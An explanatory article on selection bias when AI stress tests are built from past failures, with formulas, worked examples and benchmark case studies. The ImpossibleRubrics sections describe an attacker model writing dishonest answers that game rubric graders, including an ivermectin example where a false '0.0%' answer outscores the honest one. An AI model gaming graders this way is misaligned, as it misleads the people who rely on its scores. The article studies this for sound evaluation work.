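# Selection bias in AI stress tests built from past failures, and how to estimate failure rates without circularity

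## What are failure-selected test sets, and what can a rate on them mean?

A failure-selected test set is a collection of test cases that evaluators keep because one or more AI systems have already failed on them. These sets appear in academic benchmarks and in AI companies' safety reports, under names like "hard subset", "challenge split" or "stress cut". They help evaluators find weak points, but failure rates on them are hard to interpret, because a system that fails on most of the kept cases may fail on only a small share of the cases they were drawn from, and on an even smaller share in ordinary use.

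An evaluator has 150 questions, each with a short file of evidence, and three chatbots that must answer from that evidence alone. A fourth model, the *attacker*, rewrites every question to try to make the chatbots claim more than the evidence supports. A fifth, the *judge*, marks each answer pass or fail. In an invented tally of the 450 answers, all three chatbots fail on 8 questions, exactly two fail on 16, exactly one fails on 20, and none fails on 106. The evaluator keeps the 24 questions on which at least two failed.

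Each question here is an *item*; in other tests an item may be a prompt, a task or a whole simulated environment. The 150 questions are the *full set*, meaning all the items available before anyone kept or dropped any based on how systems did on them. The 24 are the *stress set*. The three chatbots are the *reference systems*, since their results determined which items entered the stress set. The attacker is also a reference system, because a different attacker would have led to a different stress set. The chatbots failed 76 times in 450 (17%) on the full set and 56 times in 72 (78%) on the stress set.

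A real benchmark, *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this. It tests models on writing rubrics, the lists of marking criteria that developers increasingly use as a reward signal when they train other models. Every item asks for a conclusion that its evidence cannot support. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score well, whether or not it is honest. A judge scores that answer and an honest one, and another model, the oracle, checks the attacker's answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. A rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the list and still scores at least as high as the honest one. The main set has 150 items. The stress set has 45 items on which at least two of three reference models failed, and only 26 of these are also in the main set.

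### Why evaluators select on failure

One reason is that easy items stop helping to distinguish between models. In the invented tally, all three chatbots pass 106 of the 150 questions, so those questions don't affect their ranking. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed on it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *Humanity's Last Exam* because of saturation. Leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam across academic subjects.

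The other reason is that finding rare failures takes many runs. If a system fails once in 2,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 60,000 runs to see 30 failures, and a person or program has to grade every run. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, gives both reasons for its hard split: an average over thousands of items can hide differences that matter, and it is expensive to compute.

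### Three routes to a stress set

Evaluators make many hard subsets by running some models on an existing test set and removing the questions those models find easy. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, did this with seven open models. From ARC, a set of school science questions, they removed most of the questions that every model answered correctly with a confidence above 0.8, along with near-duplicates and questions that had probably leaked into training data. ARC shrank from 3,530 questions to 1,097, and the best model's score fell from 93.9% to 83.0%. This filter is fairly gentle, since a wrong or hesitant answer from just one model keeps a question from being removed as easy.

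*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that check medical reasoning step by step, uses a stricter filter. An item entered its 700-item hard subset only if GPT-4o-mini got the underlying question wrong in all eight attempts and the item met three further conditions. Yet nine frontier models scored, on average, only 1.5 points lower on that subset than on the full 6,500 items. The gap was probably small because the filter tested whether a model could answer the question, while the benchmark tests whether it can spot a faulty step. How much a stress set raises the failure rate depends on how closely the test used to select items resembles the test being reported, and may depend little on how strict the filter is.

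A second route is to have people write new items until a model fails. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 specialists submitted questions. The organisers tested each one on several leading models before any human reviewer saw it, and rejected those the models could answer. They logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000, which went on to expert review, and 2,500 questions ended up in the exam. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues state that such low scores are "partially by design".

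This route provides no natural full set to use as a denominator. The 70,000 attempts are a poor substitute because they record people trying to beat particular models, presumably with many rewrites of the same idea. A failure rate over them would depend on the contributors' persistence as much as on the models.

Companies with a product in use have a third option, which is to collect failures from real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, with a warning that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. The full set behind such a collection is all use of the product, which outsiders cannot see and which changes over time.

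### Three rates

Write $p_i$ for the chance that a given system fails on item $i$. It is a chance because most models give different answers when someone runs them again. For a full set of $N$ items and a stress set $S$,

$$\text{full-set rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{stress rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_i, \qquad \text{deployment rate} = \sum_{x} w_x\, p_x ,$$

where $w_x$ is the share of real requests that are of kind $x$. An evaluator can estimate the full-set rate without running everything, by using an *unselected sample*: items drawn without regard to any system's results. The stress rate averages the same chances over fewer items. The deployment rate is a different sort of object, because its weights come from the behaviour of users, and no test set contains them.

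The first two rates are easy to confuse when a benchmark's name covers both sets. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes its Hard subset as 1,000 examples that are especially difficult for current frontier models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scores 62.6% on the full set and 40.1% on Hard. Someone who sees only the second score will think the model is much worse than someone who sees only the first.

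The step from full-set rate to deployment rate gets less attention, and it can be the larger one. Eleven models failed on between 8% and 26% of the 150-item set that Qin and colleagues call "unbiased". That word is fair if it refers to the tested systems' results. But Qin and colleagues wrote every item to demand an answer that the evidence cannot give, and a strong attacker then worked on each rubric, so the set doesn't resemble anyone's ordinary workload.

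A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests how much the attacker matters. On 18 of the stress items, the researchers removed the attacker, had an ordinary model write five answers to each question, and used the rubric to pick the best. For 5 items, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have picked an honest one. On the other 13, the rubric's top choice was honest every time. Thirteen items and a single rubric-writing model are too few to establish a deployment rate, but the result is reason enough not to treat the 8–26% as one.

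Some evaluators try to convert the failure rate on such a test set into a rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI's fairness test uses over 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. OpenAI describes these prompts as an order of magnitude more difficult than standard traffic and divides the result by ten before reporting it. Using a fixed divisor assumes that the ratio between the two rates stays the same for every later model, which is doubtful when the prompts were selected based on one older model's behaviour.

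### Circularity

*Circularity* means using the same system, run or data both to choose the items and to measure the failure rate on them. Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of failing on each of 40 items and never fails on the other 110. In one run it fails on about 20. If an evaluator keeps only those 20 items and calculates the failure rate from the same run, the rate will be 100%. If the evaluator runs the unchanged chatbot on them again, it will fail on about 10, or 50%. This is *regression to the mean*, in which items picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Phan and colleagues saw a version of this effect when models scored slightly above zero on an exam built from questions that models had failed. They attributed those scores to noise in the models' answers.

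The error long predates AI benchmarks. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) described it in brain imaging as "double dipping". A brain scan consists of perhaps 100,000 small volumes, or voxels. Researchers commonly select the voxels that respond to some condition and then measure the response of those voxels. They are double dipping if they use the same scans for both steps.

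Their demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two judgement tasks. The researchers first used all the scans to pick voxels whose activity differed between conditions. Then they trained a simple classifier on half of the scans and used it to predict which task a person was doing in the other half. It was right more than 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They repeated the procedure with random numbers in place of the scans and got equivalent results. The test half was not independent, because the researchers had already used it to choose the voxels.

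When the researchers chose voxels from data independent of the test half, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and in telling the two tasks apart in the real scans. Accuracy in telling what category of picture people saw fell to about 75% but stayed statistically significant, so the circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect. A stress set is likely to contain a similar mix of items that are hard for the system and items it failed by chance.

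Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted number. They remarked that circularity "beautifies results", so authors and journals have some incentive to tolerate it. In a failure-selected test, the distortion makes the tested systems look worse, which suits anyone who wants to present a difficult benchmark.

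One remedy is to select with one set of data and measure with another. In brain imaging, for example, researchers can use the odd-numbered scanning runs to choose voxels and the even-numbered runs to measure the result. Another is to select by a criterion that cannot depend on the noise, such as anatomy. The equivalent in AI testing would be to choose items by topic.

Fresh data solves less of the problem in AI testing than in neuroscience. A neuroscientist usually wants to know about the selected region, which independent data can measure, but a reader of a safety report usually wants to know about the full set or about deployment. In the example of the 40 uncertain items, the second run corrects the rate from 100% to 50%, which is a valid stress rate for the 20 selected items. The full-set rate is 13%, and it can't be estimated by rerunning only those 20 items, however many times.

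A stronger precaution is to measure with a *held-out model* or a *held-out attacker*, one that played no part in choosing the items. This removes the disadvantage specific to the system used to select the items, but they were still picked for being troublesome.

### What a stress set is good for

Finding faults doesn't require a failure rate, because a single case can show what went wrong, however rare it is. One item in *ImpossibleRubrics* asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence provided includes no prevention trials. A rubric written by the model Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no effect. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence doesn't support any such number, scored 36.

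Stress sets also suit regression testing (unrelated to regression to the mean), in which developers rerun old failures after each change to see whether a repaired fault has come back. The change in results on a fixed list of items is what matters. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) separates selection from measurement by date, using past runs to select the items and only later runs to compute the result.

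A third use of failure-selected test sets is to compare systems, provided that none of those systems was used to select the items. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) offers some support for this. The researchers used Qwen3 models to choose 100-item subsets that separate strong models from weak ones, and the subsets still improved separation on all six benchmarks when tested on Qwen2.5 models or a cross-model group. However, the researchers chose the items to tell models apart rather than to collect failures, so the result only partly applies to failure-selected sets.

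All three uses can miss failures on items that the reference systems passed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that weaker models may still fail items that the strongest reference models all solve, and a new model can lose an ability that its predecessors had. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a random 10% of the easy items, so each easy item had a known chance of being kept, called its *inclusion probability*, of 0.1. If a later model fails one of the kept easy items, an evaluator who knows this probability can count that failure as about ten failures in the original set.

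## How much does selecting on past failures raise the failure rate?

Selecting on past failures can leave a failure rate unchanged or multiply it many times. The size of the increase depends on how unevenly failures are spread across the items and how much the tested model and the reference system fail on the same items.

### A formula for the selected rate

An evaluator runs a reference model $r$ once on each item in the full set, keeps the items it failed, and runs a tested model $m$ on those. On item $i$, the reference model fails with probability $p_{r,i}$ and the tested model with probability $p_{m,i}$. The averages of these probabilities over the full set, $\bar p_r$ and $\bar p_m$, are the two models' full-set failure rates.

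Assume that the two runs are independent given the item, so that for any one item, the result of one run tells us nothing about the result of the other. Both models then fail on item $i$ with chance $p_{m,i}\,p_{r,i}$. By the definition of covariance, the average of that product over the full set is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{m,i}\,p_{r,i} = \bar p_m\,\bar p_r + \mathrm{Cov}(p_m, p_r).$$

Only a share $\bar p_r$ of the items survives the selection. Dividing by that share gives the failure rate to expect on the survivors:

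$$\text{rate of } m \text{ where } r \text{ failed} = \bar p_m + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_m, p_r)}{\bar p_r}.$$

The first term is the tested model's failure rate on the full set. The covariance measures whether the same items are hard for both models. It is positive when items that are harder than average for one model tend to be harder than average for the other, and negative when one model tends to do well where the other does badly. Dividing by the reference model's failure rate makes the effect larger when the reference seldom fails, because the few items it does fail on then include a higher share of hard ones.

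The formula also applies when we retest the reference model on its own stress set. Then $m = r$, and the covariance becomes the variance of the model's chance of failure across items, which is zero only if that chance is the same for every item.

The selected rate also can't exceed $\bar p_m / \bar p_r$, because the two models can't fail together on more items than the tested model fails on. For example, if the tested model fails on 2% of the full set and the reference model fails on 12.5%, the tested model can fail on at most 16% of the selected items.

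Software engineers worked out most of this in the 1980s for a different purpose. They hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, so that one version could catch another's errors. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that such versions do not fail independently, and how theorists, starting with Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, traced the cause to the inputs, some of which are hard for everyone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the first equation above for AI components that back each other up. If the covariance is positive, both components fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

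The covariance can't be negative if one underlying difficulty drives both failure chances and neither chance falls as the difficulty rises (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). Littlewood and Miller showed that it can be negative when designers force the versions to differ. AI-written software seems to follow the usual pattern of positive covariance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs written by AI agents and found groups that failed on the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Most of the 48 had no failures, so the overlap comes from a minority. A positive covariance is still the natural starting assumption for two AI models, but its size has to be estimated from data.

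The formula assumes that the two models fail independently given the item. That may not hold if an attacker writes a new attack for each round of testing and both models face the same text, because they may fail together when the text is effective. The formula still works if the evaluator treats the text as part of the item.

### One population, worked through

Suppose a full set of 1,000 items contains 100 weak spots and 900 ordinary items. The reference fails with probability 0.8 on each weak spot and 0.05 on each ordinary item. A typical run produces 80 failures on the weak spots and 45 on the ordinary items. The true failure rate is 12.5%.

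The evaluator keeps those 125 items. The reference model fails all of them on the run used to select them, as would any model whose own failures were selected. On a fresh run, it fails about 64 of the 80 weak spots and 2 of the 45 ordinary items, or 53% of the total. The formula also gives 0.125 + 0.0506/0.125 = 0.53, where 0.125 is the mean failure chance and 0.0506 is the variance.

Another model with the same failure chances on the same items also fails 53% of the selected items. If a model has just as many weak spots but they are independent of the reference model's, the covariance is zero and it fails 12.5%, the same as its full-set rate. If its weak spots never coincide with the reference model's, the covariance is negative and it fails 8%, below its full-set rate. All of these models have the same failure rate on the full set, so selection can change how models rank.

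The fall from 100% to 53% is regression to the mean. The 45 ordinary items got into the stress set through bad luck, and nearly all pass the next time. The 53% rate is still higher than the full set's 12.5% because weak spots make up 64% of the stress set but only 10% of the full set.

Other populations with the same 12.5% failure rate can give very different stress rates. If every item has a 12.5% chance of failing, the selected items failed only by chance, and a fresh run on them gives a 12.5% failure rate. If the model always fails on 125 items and never on the rest, a fresh run on the selected items gives 100%. Neither the full-set rate nor the stress rate determines the other, so a fixed divisor can't reliably convert between them.

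Selecting on past failures raises the failure rate by the largest factor when failures are rare, and rare failures are often the ones safety testers care about. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 items are weak spots that each have an 80% chance of failing, and the other 990 each have a 0.5% chance. The failure rate on the full set is 1.3%. If only the items that failed in one run are tested again, about 50% of them fail, which is 38 times the full-set rate.

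The amount of luck in a single run of a real model varies, but it can be considerable. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a paper on the effects of updating commercial models, cites a study that looked for items whose results had changed between model versions. With one run per version, the comparison wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged items and missed 42% of those that had reliably changed.

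Selecting the best result causes the same problem in the opposite direction, making a system look better than it is. If a developer tries several versions and reports the score of the best one, that score is partly luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. In one of its tests, with two candidates of similar quality, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time.

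### Requiring more than one failure

Evaluators can keep out most of the unlucky items by demanding repeated failures. Under the rule "at least two of three runs failed", a weak spot enters the stress set with probability 0.896 and an ordinary item with probability 0.007. The formula needs only one change. Write $s_i$ for the chance that item $i$ passes the selection rule, and

$$\text{rate of } m \text{ on the selected items} = \bar p_m + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_m, s)}{\bar s}.$$

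In the population with the 12.5% rate, different rules give these results:

| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept, of 1,000 | Reference, selecting runs | Reference, fresh run | Model with unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | – | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One run, failed | 125 | 100% | 53% | 12.5% |
| At least two of three runs failed | 96 | 84% | 75% | 12.5% |
| All eight of eight runs failed | 17 | 100% | 80% | 12.5% |

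The stricter two-of-three rule makes the failure rate more repeatable, narrowing the gap between the selecting runs and a fresh run from 47 points to about 10. It also moves the fresh-run rate further from the full-set rate of 12.5%, because the stress set now consists almost entirely of weak spots.

A stricter selection rule can't raise the fresh-run failure rate above 80%, the model's failure chance on its worst items. Requiring eight failures in eight runs reaches that rate but discards 83 of the 100 weak spots.

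Under any of these rules, the selecting runs remain useless for measuring the failure rate. If the rule requires at least two failures in three runs, the failure rate in those runs must average at least 67%, because every selected item failed at least twice. Even for the model with the same 12.5% risk on every item, the rule would keep about 43 of the 1,000 items. Those items would have an average failure rate of 68% in the selecting runs and 12.5% in a fresh run.

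The arithmetic is the same when three different reference models take one run each, as in the stress set of *ImpossibleRubrics*. If all three share the weak spots in the example, the failure rate on a fresh run of any of them is 75%. On the selecting runs, the average failure rate across the three models is at least 67%, but one model's rate may be lower.

### When the rise is small

The nine frontier models lost an average of only 1.5 points on the hard subset of *MedPRMBench*, although by this reasoning its filter of eight failures in eight attempts should have made it very hard. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.4 to 72.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, at 3.5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score did not change. These scores combine success at flagging wrong steps with success at accepting correct ones, so they are not failure rates, but a large rise in failures would have lowered them.

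The main reason is probably that the filter tested answering a question, which is a different task from spotting a faulty step. In the formula, $s$ then depends on how hard the question is to answer, while $p_m$ depends on how hard the planted error is to notice, and these two difficulties need not be correlated.

The benchmark's other results suggest they may not. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 89.8% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA and scored 67.8 at judging steps. GPT-5.2 correctly answered only 60.7% but scored 74.6 at judging steps. This is weak evidence because it compares models, whereas the formula compares items. The question-answering test also accepted only a bare letter as an answer, which put some models at a disadvantage.

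Another reason to expect little change is that the researchers had already used the same eight attempts to build the full set, keeping only questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong at least half the time. The 1.5 points are therefore the difference between a filtered set and a more strictly filtered one. Filtering a second time on the same attempts adds less. In the worked population, requiring at least four failures in eight already brings the fresh-run failure rate to nearly 80%, and requiring all eight adds almost nothing.

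Selecting on GPT-4o-mini's failures may not explain even those points, because the researchers also selected the subset in three other ways. They required the planted error to leave the final answer unchanged, which they expected to make the error harder to notice. They also required each wrong step to contain only one type of error, and they took the 700 cases with the lowest severity scores.

### Humanity's Last Exam

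In *Humanity's Last Exam* the filter and the test used the same task, and the effect was large. The organisers put each proposed question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview when the question had no image. A question with a short written answer had to defeat every model. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, to allow for a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues then ran the finished exam on eight models:

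| Model at launch | Used to admit questions? | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | no | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text-only questions) | no | 13.4% | 80% |

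The four models from the admission check had initially failed nearly every question because the questions were selected for those failures. On a fresh run, they still failed 92% to 97% of them. Regression to the mean lowered their failure rates by only a few points, compared with 47 in the worked example, because these models would fail most of the admitted questions almost every time.

Grok 2 was not used in the check and still failed 97% of the questions. Either its failures covaried strongly with those of the models used to select the questions, or the submitted questions were already so hard that selection could barely raise the failure rate. The launch scores can't distinguish these explanations because nobody ran Grok 2 on the rejected questions.

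All of these scores are now out of date. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 Wikipedia's article on the exam listed 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the text-only questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested eight newer models, none of them from the admission check, and averaged five runs on every question to reduce noise.

### Selection makes models look overconfident

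The last column of the table shows a less obvious effect, on calibration. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration error* is a kind of average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Calibration depends on the whole set of answers, so removing the correct ones destroys it.

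Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. An evaluator keeps only the 300 it got wrong. On those questions, the model's confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 0%, so it looks overconfident by 70 percentage points, even though it is calibrated on the full set.

Running the model again on the 300 failed questions may or may not fix this. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on every run, it will get about 210 of the 300 right and look calibrated again. If it always gets the same 700 right and the same 300 wrong, it will score 0% again. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the model fails with probability 0.9 on 250 harder questions and 0.1 on the other 750, which still averages 30%. The evaluator then keeps about 225 of the harder questions and 75 of the easier ones, and on a fresh run the model gets about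 30% of them right. If it still reports 70% confidence, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 points on the stress set but matches it on the full set.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter lowers accuracy, but they don't allow for the filter when they discuss calibration. They argue that models that score so badly ought to recognise their uncertainty, and they take the high calibration errors as a sign of confabulation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) disputes that reading because a model that invented every answer and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. That objection is sound, but it doesn't address the effect of selection.

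Selection probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's reported calibration error. An error of 89% with almost no correct answers means that GPT-4o typically claimed about 90% confidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on about one in ten answers given with that confidence. About 13,000 questions passed the admission check. If GPT-4o was about as confident on all of them as on those in the final exam, a calibrated GPT-4o would have needed about 130,000 questions to make that many confident mistakes, but the organisers logged only a little over 70,000 attempts.

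This rough count assumes that each attempt was one question put to the models. It suggests that GPT-4o was overconfident on the submitted questions even before the filter exaggerated the problem. But experts wrote those questions to defeat models like GPT-4o, so we can't infer much from the count about its calibration on ordinary questions.

Overconfidence can arise without selection on a model's own failures. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures, which were chosen because they were unsolved. The model's stated chances averaged 62% across 87 conjectures, but it resolved only 9 (10%). Of the 17 conjectures it gave a 70% to 79% chance, it resolved 3. The stated chances still carried some information, since a conjecture the model resolved had a higher stated chance than one it didn't about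 71% of the time. One could object that open conjectures are also selected on past failures, with mathematicians as the reference system.

Results on easier material are the opposite. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, a subject that *Humanity's Last Exam* emphasises. The two tests differ in difficulty and in how their makers chose questions, so we can't attribute the contrast to selection alone. Measuring how much selection contributes to the models' calibration errors on the exam would require their stated confidence on the questions that the admission check rejected.

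## Why does the choice of reference models change the ranking?

In the earlier example, the reference model (A) failed 53% of the stress set, while a model with entirely different weak spots (B) failed only 8%, although both failed 12.5% of the full set. Of the 1,000 items in the full set, 100 are hard only for A, 100 are hard only for B, and 800 are easy for both. As before, each model has a 0.8 chance of failing an item that is hard for it and a 0.05 chance of failing one that is easy for it.

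An evaluator runs A once, keeps the 125 items it failed, and then gives those items to both models in a fresh run:

| Items that A failed | Number kept | A fails again | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only for A | 80 | 64 | 4 |
| Hard only for B | 5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Easy for both | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 125 | 66 (53%) | 10 (8%) |

B now looks far more reliable than A. If the evaluator had built the test from B's failures instead, B would fail 53% of it and A would fail 8%.

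The effect can also hide a large real difference. Suppose 300 items instead of 100 are hard only for B, which raises B's full-set rate to 27.5%. The 125 items that A failed then include about 15 that are hard for B. B fails 14% of the stress set, while A still fails 53%. So B fails more than twice as often as A on the full set but only about a quarter as often on the stress set.

Selecting with both models removes the unfairness between A and B, but not the unfairness between them and everyone else. Return to the case where A and B each have 100 hard items, and add a model C with 100 hard items of its own, all among the 800 that are easy for A and B. All three models fail 12.5% of the full set. Their failure rates on a fresh run depend on the selection rule:

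| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A failed | 125 | 53% | 8% | 8% |
| A or B failed | 240 | 30% | 30% | 8% |
| A and B both failed | 10 | 35% | 35% | 7% |

This example is extreme because the models share no hard items. Real models share many, and how much a ranking changes depends on how many they share.

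### Filtering with eighteen models in turn

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with 18 language models. It used each model in turn as the reference model to filter four datasets, then tested all 18 on every filtered version. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

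The models were from the BERT generation and had 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers build such a model by fine-tuning a general-purpose *base model*, which means training it further on examples of one task. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are different systems but have a lot in common.

The filtering method, AFLite, works in rounds:

1. Fine-tune the reference model on a small part of the training data (10% for MNLI and SNLI, 5,000 examples for the other two). Use it to turn every item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the item.
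2. Split the training items at random, train a simple classifier on the vectors in one part, and use it to predict the answers to the other part and to all the evaluation items. Do this for many random splits.
3. For each item, work out the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove every evaluation item whose share reaches a fixed threshold. Remove the most predictable training items as well.
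5. Start again with the remaining items, and stop when a round finds too few predictable training items or the training set has shrunk to its target size.

Phang and colleagues adapted the method so that the classifiers never trained on evaluation items. With most reference models, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation items.

AFLite keeps an item if simple classifiers often get it wrong when given the reference model's representation of it. It doesn't use the reference model's own answers. Phang and colleagues also trained the copies they tested separately from the copies they filtered with, and averaged over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs. This rules out the simplest form of circularity, in which a model is tested on items chosen because it got them wrong. If a model still does unusually badly on items filtered with its own base model, the likely cause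 is weaknesses the two copies share.

Filtering made the datasets much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%. Stronger reference models generally produced lower scores on all four datasets, although most models stayed far above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

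The weakest models were a partial exception. On three of the datasets, they scored slightly better when a stronger model did the filtering. One explanation from Phang and colleagues is that some items are easier for weak models than for strong ones. A weak reference model would filter those items out, while a strong one would leave them in for the weak models to answer correctly.

The order of the models also changed with the reference model. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong models changed the order drastically. On the other two datasets, the better models tended to stay ahead, but the order still varied. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank after filtering with its own base model. No model rose, and almost every model fell, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

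### Is it bias or noise?

Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings may also be unstable because a strong filter leaves items on which every model is close to guessing. On the most heavily filtered MNLI and SNLI sets, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

The scores on the full sets support this reading. Seven of the 18 models scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on unfiltered MNLI, so their order was already fragile before filtering. On Cosmos QA, the same seven ranged from 74.4% to 87.6%, and the strong models mostly kept their lead after filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators had disagreed, which may have added another kind of noise.

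Noise can't easily explain why models fell in the ranking when their own base model did the filtering. Random shuffling pushes some models down and others up, and models near the bottom should mostly rise, but none did. Noise probably caused much of the general instability, and weaknesses shared with the base model probably caused the consistent fall. It is less clear how much these models' scores dropped, because Phang and colleagues report the effect in ranks. When all the scores lie within ten percentage points, a model may fall several places by losing only a few points.

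### People writing against a model

The same penalty seems to appear when people write items to defeat a model. Phang and colleagues checked two such datasets, ANLI and AdversarialQA. ANLI uses the same task as MNLI and was collected in three rounds. People wrote items to defeat BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. AdversarialQA tests reading comprehension and has separate parts written to defeat BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large.

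About half the tested models were at chance on ANLI's first round. On the second and third rounds, most were at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on those rounds, which means it picked wrong answers more often than random guessing would. A model is likely to do this on items that were chosen because it got them wrong.

Results on AdversarialQA were broadly similar, though almost all the models scored well above chance. The parts written against stronger models were harder for every model.

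This evidence is much more limited than the filtering experiment's. The tests included only two of the models that writers had worked against, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, and neither was among the strongest. Phang and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from it, but they recommend that researchers test a wide range of models and avoid judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

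### A filter built with one model, tested on stronger ones

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found another case of a selecting model scoring below chance. He studied 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. He was concerned that a model might pick the right answer from the options alone, for instance because only one reads like real law. A benchmark with this flaw would overstate how well models reason about law.

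To find such items, he gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a "blind" test, showing it the options without the question in eight random orders. He removed an item if Haiku picked the right option at least five times, so Haiku was right at most four times on each of the 8,128 items he kept. A high blind score on these items counts against the benchmark, because it means a model can still answer them without the question.

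Haiku's blind score fell from 38.3% during the filtering to 20.4% on the items that remained, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on those items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Sonnet 4.6 32.0%.

Some models score above chance only because they favour one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, because A was the right answer more often than any other letter. Ovcharov corrected for this by subtracting a baseline, the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 percentage points above its baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 models that took no part in the filtering all scored within 3.1 points of their baselines.

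The exam had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorised it. Ovcharov tested whether they could reproduce a hidden wrong option word for word, and on some items they could. But they were no more likely to answer those items blind than the other items, so he found no sign that memory explained the excess.

His data also show that the filter lowered the rank of Haiku, the selecting model. He tested 13 models on the kept items and on a sample of 200 rejected ones. Weighting the two groups by their share of the exam gives Haiku a blind score of about 40% on the full set. It ranks around third, behind GPT-5.6 at about 60% and Sonnet 4.6 at about 45%, and roughly level with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B. On the kept items alone, Haiku comes last. These scores come from a separate run, so the drop doesn't come only from reusing the results that selected the items.

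The more often a model picked the same option as Haiku, the further its score on the kept items tended to fall below its score on the rejected ones. Ovcharov measured both for the other 12 models. The correlation was 0.89, but Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of it. Without that model the correlation is 0.58, which is weak evidence with only 11 models left. The pattern does agree with what Phang and colleagues found for models that share a base.

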